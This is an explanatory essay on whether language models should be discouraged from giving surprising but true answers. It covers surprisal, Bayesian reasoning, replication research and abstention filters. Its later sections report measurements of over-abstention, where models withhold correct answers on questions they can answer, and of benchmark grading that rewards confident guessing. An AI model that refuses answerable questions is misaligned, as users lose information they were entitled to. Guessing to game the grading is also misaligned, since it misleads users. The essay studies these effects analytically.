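# Should a Language Model Be Discouraged from Saying Surprising True Things?

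## What makes a true answer surprising?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such programs, and people often ask them factual questions. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong and read just as fluently. Researchers call these hallucinations. Many of the remedies hold back an answer that looks out of place. It may look that way because the model gave it a low probability, because the model answered differently on a second try, or because the people who rated it found it odd. Wrong answers often do look out of place, so these remedies work to a degree, but they also remove correct answers that look out of place.

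### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

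P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

A passage of four tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of 1/16, so a long passage is improbable merely because it is long. Developers train the model to give higher probability to text that people wrote. They do this by reducing minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, describes this quantity as how "surprised" the model is.

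Picking a token from the computed probabilities is called sampling, and there are several ways to do it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a random draw. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature leaves every token some chance, however improbable, while top-k rules out all tokens below the cutoff. With k set to 40, the 41st most probable token cannot appear, even where it begins the right answer.

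A base model has learned only to predict text. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base had to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Part of that further training is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. People first judge samples of the model's output, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that imitates those judgments and turns any piece of text into a score. Finally they train the language model to produce text that the reward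 model scores highly. The score tracks human approval, and as Casper and colleagues stress, approval can differ from the truth. A correct answer that raters find implausible may therefore earn less than a familiar mistake. (Researchers also link this kind of training to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs bunch around a few typical answers.)

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A chatbot's confidence in an answer is hard to measure because it can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", and each wording has its own probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples many responses to each question, uses another model to reduce each response to a short answer, and takes the share of the most common answer as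 the confidence. By this measure, base models that answered directly were well calibrated across several sets of questions, but further training with reinforcement learning disrupted this calibration.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell truth from falsehood. If half the statements on a list are true, someone who gives each one a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't show which statements are true. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "discrimination" for the ability to rank true claims above false ones.

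When a model has too little information to answer a question, it can abstain, which *Twin Worlds* (2026) defines as explicitly refraining from answering, most simply by saying "I don't know". *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this behaviour with two rates. The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. The over-abstention rate is the more relevant measure of lost truths, but it doesn't distinguish surprising answers from dull ones.

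### Four things that "surprising" can mean

The simplest way for a true answer to be surprising is for its wording to be improbable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox et al., 2025) compares "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". Both are good English, but a model should give the first a higher probability because people write about a man far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. The less probable sentence is still the true one if Cordelia is the person who went.

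An answer can also differ from most of the model's other samples, or from other models' answers. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney seven times and Canberra three times. Canberra is the less common answer, but it is correct.

An answer can also be surprising because the listener expected something else. Most people who hear that a banana is botanically a berry and a strawberry is not will suspect a joke, but a botanist will not. Expectation in this sense belongs to a particular listener or to a community, such as the experts in a field, and experts can expect the wrong thing as well.

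Lastly, the world may have changed since people wrote the text that the model learned from. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives the example of a great many sentences on the web that called George Bush president of the United States, when the president was by then Barack Obama. Counting sentences gives the old answer. The chatbots that denied the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made the same mistake.

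An answer can be surprising in one of these senses but not in another. The fact about bananas is common on quiz pages, so it is quite probable as text and a model may well repeat it across samples, but it still surprises the listener. The sentence about Cordelia is improbable as text but doesn't surprise anyone who knows her. The answer "Canberra" disagrees with the imagined samples but agrees with the written record, and any Australian expects it. Naming a new president contradicts the old text and very likely all the samples, but a listener who watched the inauguration expects it. So a filter based on agreement among samples would pass the banana fact and block "Canberra", while a filter based on listeners' reactions might do the reverse.

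### Being right and being expected

Whether an answer is likely to be right is a separate question from how expected it was. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, given all the evidence now available. Let q be the answer's expectedness, which is the probability that a listener, a reference model, or the model's own other samples assigned to it beforehand.

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of q, so rarer answers have higher surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. An answer expected half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, one expected one time in eight has 3 bits, and one expected one time in a thousand has about 10.

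Suppose a colleague works at the office seven days out of eight and otherwise at home. Before anyone has checked, "she is at home today" has q = 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits, and "she is at the office" has q = 7/8 and a surprisal of about 0.2 bits. Then she joins a video call from her kitchen. The probability p that she is at home rises to, say, 0.99, but q is still 1/8 because it is the probability people would have given before the call. The surprising answer is now almost certainly right.

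The value of q depends on whose expectation it measures. The colleague's husband, who had breakfast with her, would have put q close to 1. In the Australian example, the samples give Canberra q = 0.3, or 1.7 bits, while a geography teacher's q would be near 1. With text, q also depends on whether it is measured for a single wording or for the answer. If a model puts 0.4 on "Paris", 0.3 on "It's Paris" and 0.2 on a longer sentence with the same answer, each wording has a probability below 0.5, but the answer has q = 0.9.

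Still, q is relevant to p. If the colleague is nearly always at the office, a vague rumour that she is at home should leave people doubtful, and raising p to a given level takes better evidence than it would for a claim that everyone expected. Once all the evidence has been considered, p already includes that doubt.

### Why probable text is a poor guide to truth

A language model learns from what people write, and people leave out what everyone knows, so how often something appears in text doesn't match how common it is in the world. Gordon and Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias and measured it using counts from roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time." Phrases such as "my eye" or "her eyes" appeared 18 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" 47,000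 times, though nearly everyone has a spleen. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often.

Gordon and Van Durme explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should be as informative as the occasion needs and no more. A speaker wouldn't normally say "the man with two legs", for example. People also write about what interests them, so they mention murder more often than breathing. Still, how often a claim appears is some evidence of whether it is true. Knext, a program that collects general claims from text, found the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the reverse 126 times. But when people judged Knext's output, claims it had found at least twice did better than claims it had found once, and further repetitions brought no improvement.

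Larger models partly outgrow this problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones overcame some of the distortion. Models that combine images and text show less progress. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one web-scale collection really describe where objects are relative to each other. They found that neither more data nor larger models compensated for this by default, but captions written to include the unstated information did help.

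A second distortion runs the other way. Text as a whole overrepresents the newsworthy, but within a given sentence the typical word is usually more probable than any particular newsworthy one. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) builds on earlier reading experiments, which found that after "Mary is a surprising person", people find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel, because they expect something worth telling. Across nine language models, the cue raised the probability of "fork", but on average the ordinary word remained more probable in every model. Mary might have used a fork, a ladle, a shoe or many other odd tools, and because these share the probability between them, no single one becomes more probable than the shovel. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did favour the fork when asked how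 well it fitted, at least where the wording made the cue explicit.

A true statement can thus be improbable text either because it is too obvious for anyone to bother writing or because it is one of many remarkable things that might have happened. An impossible statement can also be fairly probable text. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether 35 base models give a higher probability to an odd sentence, such as one where a car is given a parking ticket "by the explorer", than to an impossible one, where the ticket is given "by the brake". On the hardest pairs of this kind, where only the impossible sentence ends with a word related to the context, no model did better than chance, and some did worse.

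Text probability gives some indication of whether a statement is true. Srey and colleagues scored short true and false statements with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Plain likelihood ranked a true statement above a false one about 73% of the time in English and 64% on average over eight languages, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing how likely the same claim was under a "factual" and a "non-factual" heading raised the English figure to 78%. Much of what makes a sentence rare, such as an uncommon name, affects both likelihoods alike and so cancels out in the comparison. The gain suggests that a good part of raw text probability reflects wording rather than truth.

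### The question

A surprise penalty is any score or rule that lowers an answer's value because its q is low, over and above the chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose a system values each answer at p minus 0.1 for every bit of surprisal, and withholds anything that scores below 0.7. Three answers come up:

| Answer | p | q | Surprisal | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.80 | given |
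| B | 0.90 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.60 | withheld |
| C | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 0.74 | given |

A and B are equally likely to be right, and both are considerably more reliable than C, which is wrong one time in four but is still shown to the user.

Everyone agrees that developers should discourage false claims, and a low p, which means a claim is improbable on all the evidence, is reason enough to doubt it. But developers seldom know p, so they use some version of q, which is easy to compute, as a stand-in. They can measure how well this works for each method. Answers like B raise the question of principle, which is whether a low q should count against an answer at all once developers know p.

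## How much extra doubt does a surprising claim deserve?

People are right to demand better evidence for a surprising claim than for an ordinary one. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much better it has to be. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1:

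odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The prior is the probability that the claim is true before considering the evidence.

Suppose a source asserts a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. Its assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. A claim with a prior of 50% starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 18 to 1, which is about 95%. A claim with a prior of 1% starts at 1 to 99 and ends at 18 to 99, which is about 15%. The second claim is still probably false, even though the source is equally reliable in both cases.

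Out of 10,000 claims with a prior of 1%, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. The source asserts 90 of the true ones and 495 of the false ones, so only 90 of its 585 assertions are correct. Most of its assertions are wrong, even though it asserts only 5% of the false claims, because there are so many more false claims than true ones.

More evidence can make the improbable claim likely. An independent check that favours truth 20 to 1 multiplies the odds by 20, to 360 to 99, which is a probability of about 78%. To bring the claim to the 95% that the ordinary claim reached from the source alone, the check would have to favour truth 99 to 1. The check also has to be independent of the source, because a second newspaper that copied the story from the first adds no evidence.

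### Miracles and lottery tickets

The philosopher David Hume applied this reasoning to miracles in 1748. He argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio of the testimony has to exceed the odds against the event. Witnesses lie or make mistakes fairly often, and all ordinary experience counts against the dead coming back to life, so Hume thought testimony would never be enough.

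*Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes a modern case from psychology, nine studies in which Daryl Bem presented evidence for precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Statistical warning signs played a part in the refutation, but the clearest sign that the effect would not replicate was its implausibility. A test that detects 80% of real effects and gives a false alarm 5% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 16. Nine independent positive results would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 69 billion to one, enough to overcome almost any prior. Anyone who remains sceptical after nine such results must therefore doubt that they are independent, since a single flaw in how a researcher runs or reports studies could produce all nine.

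Some very improbable claims need no extra doubt. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 4,729 has won a lottery with 10,000 tickets. That outcome had a prior probability of q = 1/10,000, a surprisal of about 13 bits, yet readers are right to believe the report. Say the newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time, and its misprints fall evenly on the other 9,999 numbers. If some other ticket had won, the chance of the newspaper printing 4,729 would be about one in a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 990,000. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 gives a 99% chance that the report is right, which is the same as the newspaper's general reliability.

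If the winning ticket belonged to the editor's brother, the report would deserve more doubt, because fraud would produce that particular report far more readily than a misprint would. So the extra doubt that a low q deserves depends on how easily errors or lies would produce this claim rather than another. The source in the first example asserted every false claim 5% of the time, however odd it was, which is why the low prior made its claim so much more doubtful.

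### Do surprising findings hold up less often?

If this reasoning is right, surprising results should fail more often when other researchers repeat the work. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports 100 attempts to repeat published studies. The 270 contributors took studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals, usually the last experiment in an article. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and recruited enough participants to have, on average, a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

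Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all of those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have replicated. Only 35 did, by the usual test of a statistically significant result in the same direction. Effects rated as more surprising replicated less often, with a rank correlation of −0.244 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation was almost the same, −0.241, when the replication teams used their own judgment of whether they had reproduced the effect. It shrank to −0.113 when the test was whether the original effect size fell within the replication's margin of error.

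That tendency is real but weak. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.327 between the original p-value and success (lower p-values mean stronger evidence). The analysis was exploratory and looked at one characteristic at a time, so it doesn't show how much surprise would add to a prediction that already used the strength of the evidence. Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology, but this may be because social psychology had more of the surprising ones.

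Still, the direction is what Bayes' rule predicts. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, modelled the research process and concluded that the replication rate depends mainly on how many of the effects researchers look for are real. With the test described above, which has a likelihood ratio of 16, about 94% of positive results are true if half the hypotheses are true. If only one hypothesis in ten is true, the figure drops to 64%, even if every researcher is honest and careful.

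In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) later tested whether outsiders could spot the weak findings. They gave short descriptions of 27 findings to 233 people without a PhD in psychology. Participants who saw only the description were right about whether a finding would replicate 59% of the time, and those who also learned how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time. A sense of what is plausible therefore has some value, and it works better combined with the evidence.

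The participants predicted much better where they largely agreed. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, the researchers' own summary of the study, nine of the ten findings that people most expected to replicate did so, and none of the four that they least expected to replicate did. Opinion was divided on the other 13, of which five replicated. These figures pool both groups of participants, so they partly reflect knowledge of the evidence. Four findings are very few to base a rule on.

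The largest recent project, SCORE, covered fields from criminology to marketing. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of 164 papers replicated, and the best measures from two groups of human forecasters predicted the results with 76% and 78% success. None of three automated methods was consistently effective. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a paper from the same project, reports that across all the human and machine predictions, the median correlation with replication results was only 0.23. This evidence is indirect, because forecasters can consider much besides surprise, such as sample size. It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond the social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* found that larger effects replicated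 more often, but left open whether surprising findings in that field replicate less often.

### When the prior is wrong

Bayes' rule can't correct a bad prior by itself. Suppose the existing evidence justified a prior of 10% for a claim, but most people gave it 1%. After hearing from the source in the first example, they would put the claim at 15% instead of the 67% it deserved. They would reject a claim that is probably true, even though they had applied the rule correctly.

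Forecasts of AI progress are a recent case in which almost everyone's estimates started too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

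Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but several were still much too cautious. He expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. The largest error was about research mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Filtering claims by consensus would have removed Schmidt's more accurate forecast and kept the survey's.

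Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores, which tend to follow a curve where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Other forecasters faced the same ambiguous trend. If many of them hedged in the same way, their agreement was much weaker evidence than their number suggests, just as nine studies with a shared flaw are weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

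The consensus was right about some things. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The company leaders' predictions also needed some discounting, since what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. And this evidence comes from one fast-moving field over a short period. An expectation deserves weight as a prior to the extent that the conditions behind it still hold. The participants who judged psychology findings had a lifetime's experience of how people behave, and people still behave much as they did. Experience of slow progress in AI was a worse guide once the pace had changed.

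### Avoiding error is only half the aim

Someone who cared only about whether a claim is true could always play safe. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example of predicting that "some country" will win the World Cup, which is almost guaranteed to be true but useless. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, argued in *The Will to Believe* (1897) that a thinker has two rules to follow, to believe truth and to shun error. These rules are different, because a person who believes nothing avoids all error but also misses every truth. James thought that how a person balances them depends partly on temperament.

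Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, went further and argued that scientists should look for improbable hypotheses. The more a hypothesis rules out, the more ways it can be wrong, so a bold and informative theory is less probable than a cautious one. Popper wanted scientists to propose such theories and then try hard to refute them. He was recommending what to test, not what to believe. The Open Science Collaboration made a similar point about its own results when it said there would hardly be any reason to do research if first ideas were always correct. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* likewise argues that the best replication rate is probably lower in the exploratory stage of a subject than later.

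Popper's observation matters for any score that uses q, because an answer can have a low q merely by being specific. Suppose a historian has to date a letter and, before opening it, thinks every year of the nineteenth century is equally likely. "The nineteenth century" has a surprisal of 0 bits, the correct decade has 3.3 and the correct year has 6.6. The historian then opens the letter and finds a date, which makes the exact year certain. Under a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the year would still score only 0.34, while the century would score 1, so a penalty meant to catch strange answers would favour the vaguer answer here.

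Listeners often prefer the opposite. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster asked participants to rank estimates in order of preference. Their 1997 paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describes one of the questions, which was about the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. Although the participants knew that the true number was 159, 90% of them preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300", the only one of the two ranges that contained it.

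Yaniv and Foster explain this by measuring an error against the precision the speaker claimed. They divide the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the width of the range. The result is about 1.5 for "120–140" and about 14 for "130–132", so the second estimate looks much worse even though both miss by nearly the same distance. In their model, a listener weighs this error against how informative the range is.

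People who give estimates also trade accuracy for informativeness. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, only 43% of the ranges contained it. To be right 95% of the time, a typical participant would have had to make the ranges about 17 times as wide, and few listeners would want ranges that wide. The ranges people gave were still informative, because wider ones went with larger errors. Yaniv and Foster also point out that a listener can reward a precise forecast at once, but usually has to wait to find out whether it was accurate.

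### A formula for the trade-off

The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), treated the choice of what to believe as a kind of bet. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) gives a simplified version, in which a reply's score is its probability of being true minus b × k/n. The question has n possible answers, the reply leaves k of them open, and b, between 0 and 1, sets how bold the speaker wants to be. The highest-scoring reply therefore leaves open every possible answer whose probability is above b/n. Dorst and Mandelkern object that a contradiction always scores 0, while a sensible guess can score less than 0, so "He'll go to Yale, and he won't" may rank above "He'll go to Yale".

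Their own proposal is a product:

value of a guess = P × J^Q

P is the probability that the guess is true, and Q is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out. J is at least 1 and expresses how much the speaker values being informative. A false guess is worth nothing, so the formula gives the guess's expected value.

Their example is a student, Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Going by past applicants, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. The formula gives these values:

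| Guess | P | Q | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With J = 1, only truth counts, and the best reply commits to nothing, much like "I don't know". As J rises, the best reply becomes more specific, and above about 10 it is "Yale", which has a 62% chance of being wrong. Dorst and Mandelkern think that people do guess this way and that it is reasonable, since no single value of J is correct. Guessing "Harvard" and leaving out Yale is not the best reply at any value of J, because the two are equally specific and Yale is more likely.

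The formula has no term for how expected the guess was. Dorst and Mandelkern considered measuring informativeness by how much an answer would change the listener's probabilities, which would have given the unlikely "NYU" more credit than "Yale". They decided against it because both answers settle the question completely. The same choice rules out a deduction for surprise. Suppose Latif's sister reports that he has paid a deposit at NYU, and NYU's probability rises to 90%. "NYU" is now worth 0.9 × J^(3/4), the same as "Yale" would have been at 90%. NYU's low prior probability has already kept the figure from rising above 90%, so a further deduction would count that prior twice.

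Other philosophers accept the trade-off but dispute the formula. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that the formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses and offers another version. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, propose a simpler account that doesn't use expected values. A more practical limitation is that the formula treats every false guess as equally bad. That works for a conversation about law schools, but a pharmacist who misstates a dose does far more harm than one who says "I don't know", and a formula for that setting would have to account for that difference.

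## What do confidence thresholds remove along with the errors?

Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives no points to a false guess and few to a reply that commits to nothing. A developer who cares about wrong doses can subtract points for errors instead, and then answering is worthwhile only when p, the chance of being right, is high enough. A confidence threshold applies this rule as a filter, estimating p for each answer and showing the answer only if the estimate is above a cutoff. Any such filter will withhold some correct answers, and how many depends mostly on how well it estimates p.

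### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that models make up facts even when their training text contains no errors. The paper begins with an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts.

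A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so the model needs to have seen the date in training. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often it hasn't, using a result that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A model can memorise a fact from a single mention. Single mentions matter here because they help estimate how many facts were never mentioned at all.

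For a person whose birthday never appeared, the true date looks no different to the model from the 364 false ones. If it names a date anyway, it will almost always be wrong. The formal result is a lower bound on a base model's error rate:

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton share is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration. The bound holds with 99% probability. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so if δ is zero, a singleton share of 20% means an error rate of at least 18%. The setting is idealised, since each fact can be written in only one way and questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Still, the bound fits the observation that models rarely get the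 capitals of countries wrong, since those appear repeatedly in training.

The errors aren't inevitable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes none, though its δ is large because people don't write like that. Later training could teach a model to abstain on facts it never saw, but the usual grading discourages this. On most tests a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it fewer points than a fair answer containing factual errors.

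### How a penalty becomes a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose what they call open-rubric scoring, in which the question comes with a statement of how errors and abstentions count. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. The expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

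Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering pays exactly when p is greater than t, and the penalty has become a confidence threshold. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving under some penalties but not others:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
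| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −1.00 |

A threshold of 0 is ordinary accuracy grading. Testers have long penalized wrong answers, but often without telling the model. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back where mistakes do more harm. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a chatbot usually still has to judge how much a mistake would matter.

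Nothing in this rule refers to q. An answer that everyone expected and one that nobody expected face the same threshold.

### What abstaining costs

Abstention can look almost free. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
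| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The cautious model answered 2 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the other model and 49 points fewer incorrectly. But the cautious model is newer and might have been able to answer more questions to begin with. A better way to measure how many correct answers caution removes is to count how many more questions the same model gets right when it has to guess.

The 2026 paper makes that comparison possible. In a new run without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. So in the first run it had withheld about 62 answers per 100 questions, of which about 6 were correct. Withholding them is well worth it if errors matter at all, since fewer than one in ten was right. But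 those 6 were more than a quarter of the questions the model could get right.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple filter on four stronger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the filter withheld the answer if they weren't. (Agreement between samples is a form of q.) Their published scores allow a rough count of what the filter removed per 100 questions:

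| Model | Correct answers lost | Errors removed | Correct share of what was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Withholding a batch of answers raises the score when the share of correct ones is below the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter raises all four models' scores, but at 0.25 it would lower those of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The filter can't separate the correct inconsistent answers from the wrong ones, so a user who would accept a one-in-three chance of an answer being right loses correct answers they would have wanted to see.

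### Adding a penalty for surprise

Now let the scoring also deduct λ points for every bit of surprisal s, whether or not the answer is correct. The expected score becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) − λs.

Multiplying by 1 − t as before gives p − t − (1 − t)λs, so answering now pays only when

p > t + (1 − t)λs.

With t = 0.75 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75 plus 0.025 for each bit. Take one answer that people thought as likely as not, and another that they expected one time in 128:

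| Answer | q | Surprisal | p | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.775 | given |
| Unexpected | 1/128 | 7 bits | 0.90 | 0.925 | withheld |

The rule hides the answer that is wrong one time in ten, which was worth 0.60 points under the original scoring, and shows the one that is wrong one time in five, which was worth only 0.20. At 10 bits the threshold reaches 100%, so the system would never give an answer that people expected less than one time in 1,024, however good the evidence. Changing t doesn't affect this, because the threshold always reaches 100% when s equals 1/λ.

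As in the example of Latif's law school, the penalty counts the prior twice if p already includes it. By Bayes' rule, getting from a prior of 1/2 to 80% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, while getting the unexpected answer from 1/128 to 90% takes a ratio of about 1,143, which is nearly 300 times as strong. The penalty raises the required ratio for the unexpected answer to about 1,566, although without the penalty any confidence above 75% was enough.

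A low q should count against an answer if the system's score leaves out the prior. A fact-checking program trained on equal numbers of true and false claims may report 90% for a claim that only one person in a hundred would have believed, because its score reflects only the evidence. Bayes' rule corrects the score by multiplying the odds, which gives a better estimate of p, and no further deduction is needed.

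A developer might also suspect that a system is overconfident about unusual answers in particular. If graded answers are available, the developer can easily check this by taking the answers to which the system assigns 90% confidence and comparing how often the expected and unexpected ones are correct. If only 70% of the unexpected ones are correct, their p is 0.70, and the ordinary threshold of 0.75 already excludes them. If 90% are correct, the system is not overconfident about them.

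### How well filters pick out the errors

A filter can have much the same effect without any explicit λ if it uses q as its estimate of p. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, measured how often different filters withhold the wrong answers and how often the right ones. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, and made every method withhold the same number of answers in each of the nine combinations. On average that was 44% of the answers. The figures for random withholding below follow from their results:

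| How the system chose what to withhold | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 55% | 45% |
| Low probability of the answer's tokens | 59% | 41% |
| The model's own rating of whether the answer is true | 75% | 25% |
| Disagreement in meaning among ten further samples | 85% | 15% |
| Training the model to abstain | 84% | 16% |

Token probability, the most literal version of q, was barely better than chance. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a threshold on token probability withheld about 15 correct answers per 100 TriviaQA questions, while a threshold on disagreement among samples withheld fewer than 4. This may be partly because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once the reasoning reaches an answer, the tokens that repeat it are very probable, even if the reasoning was bad.

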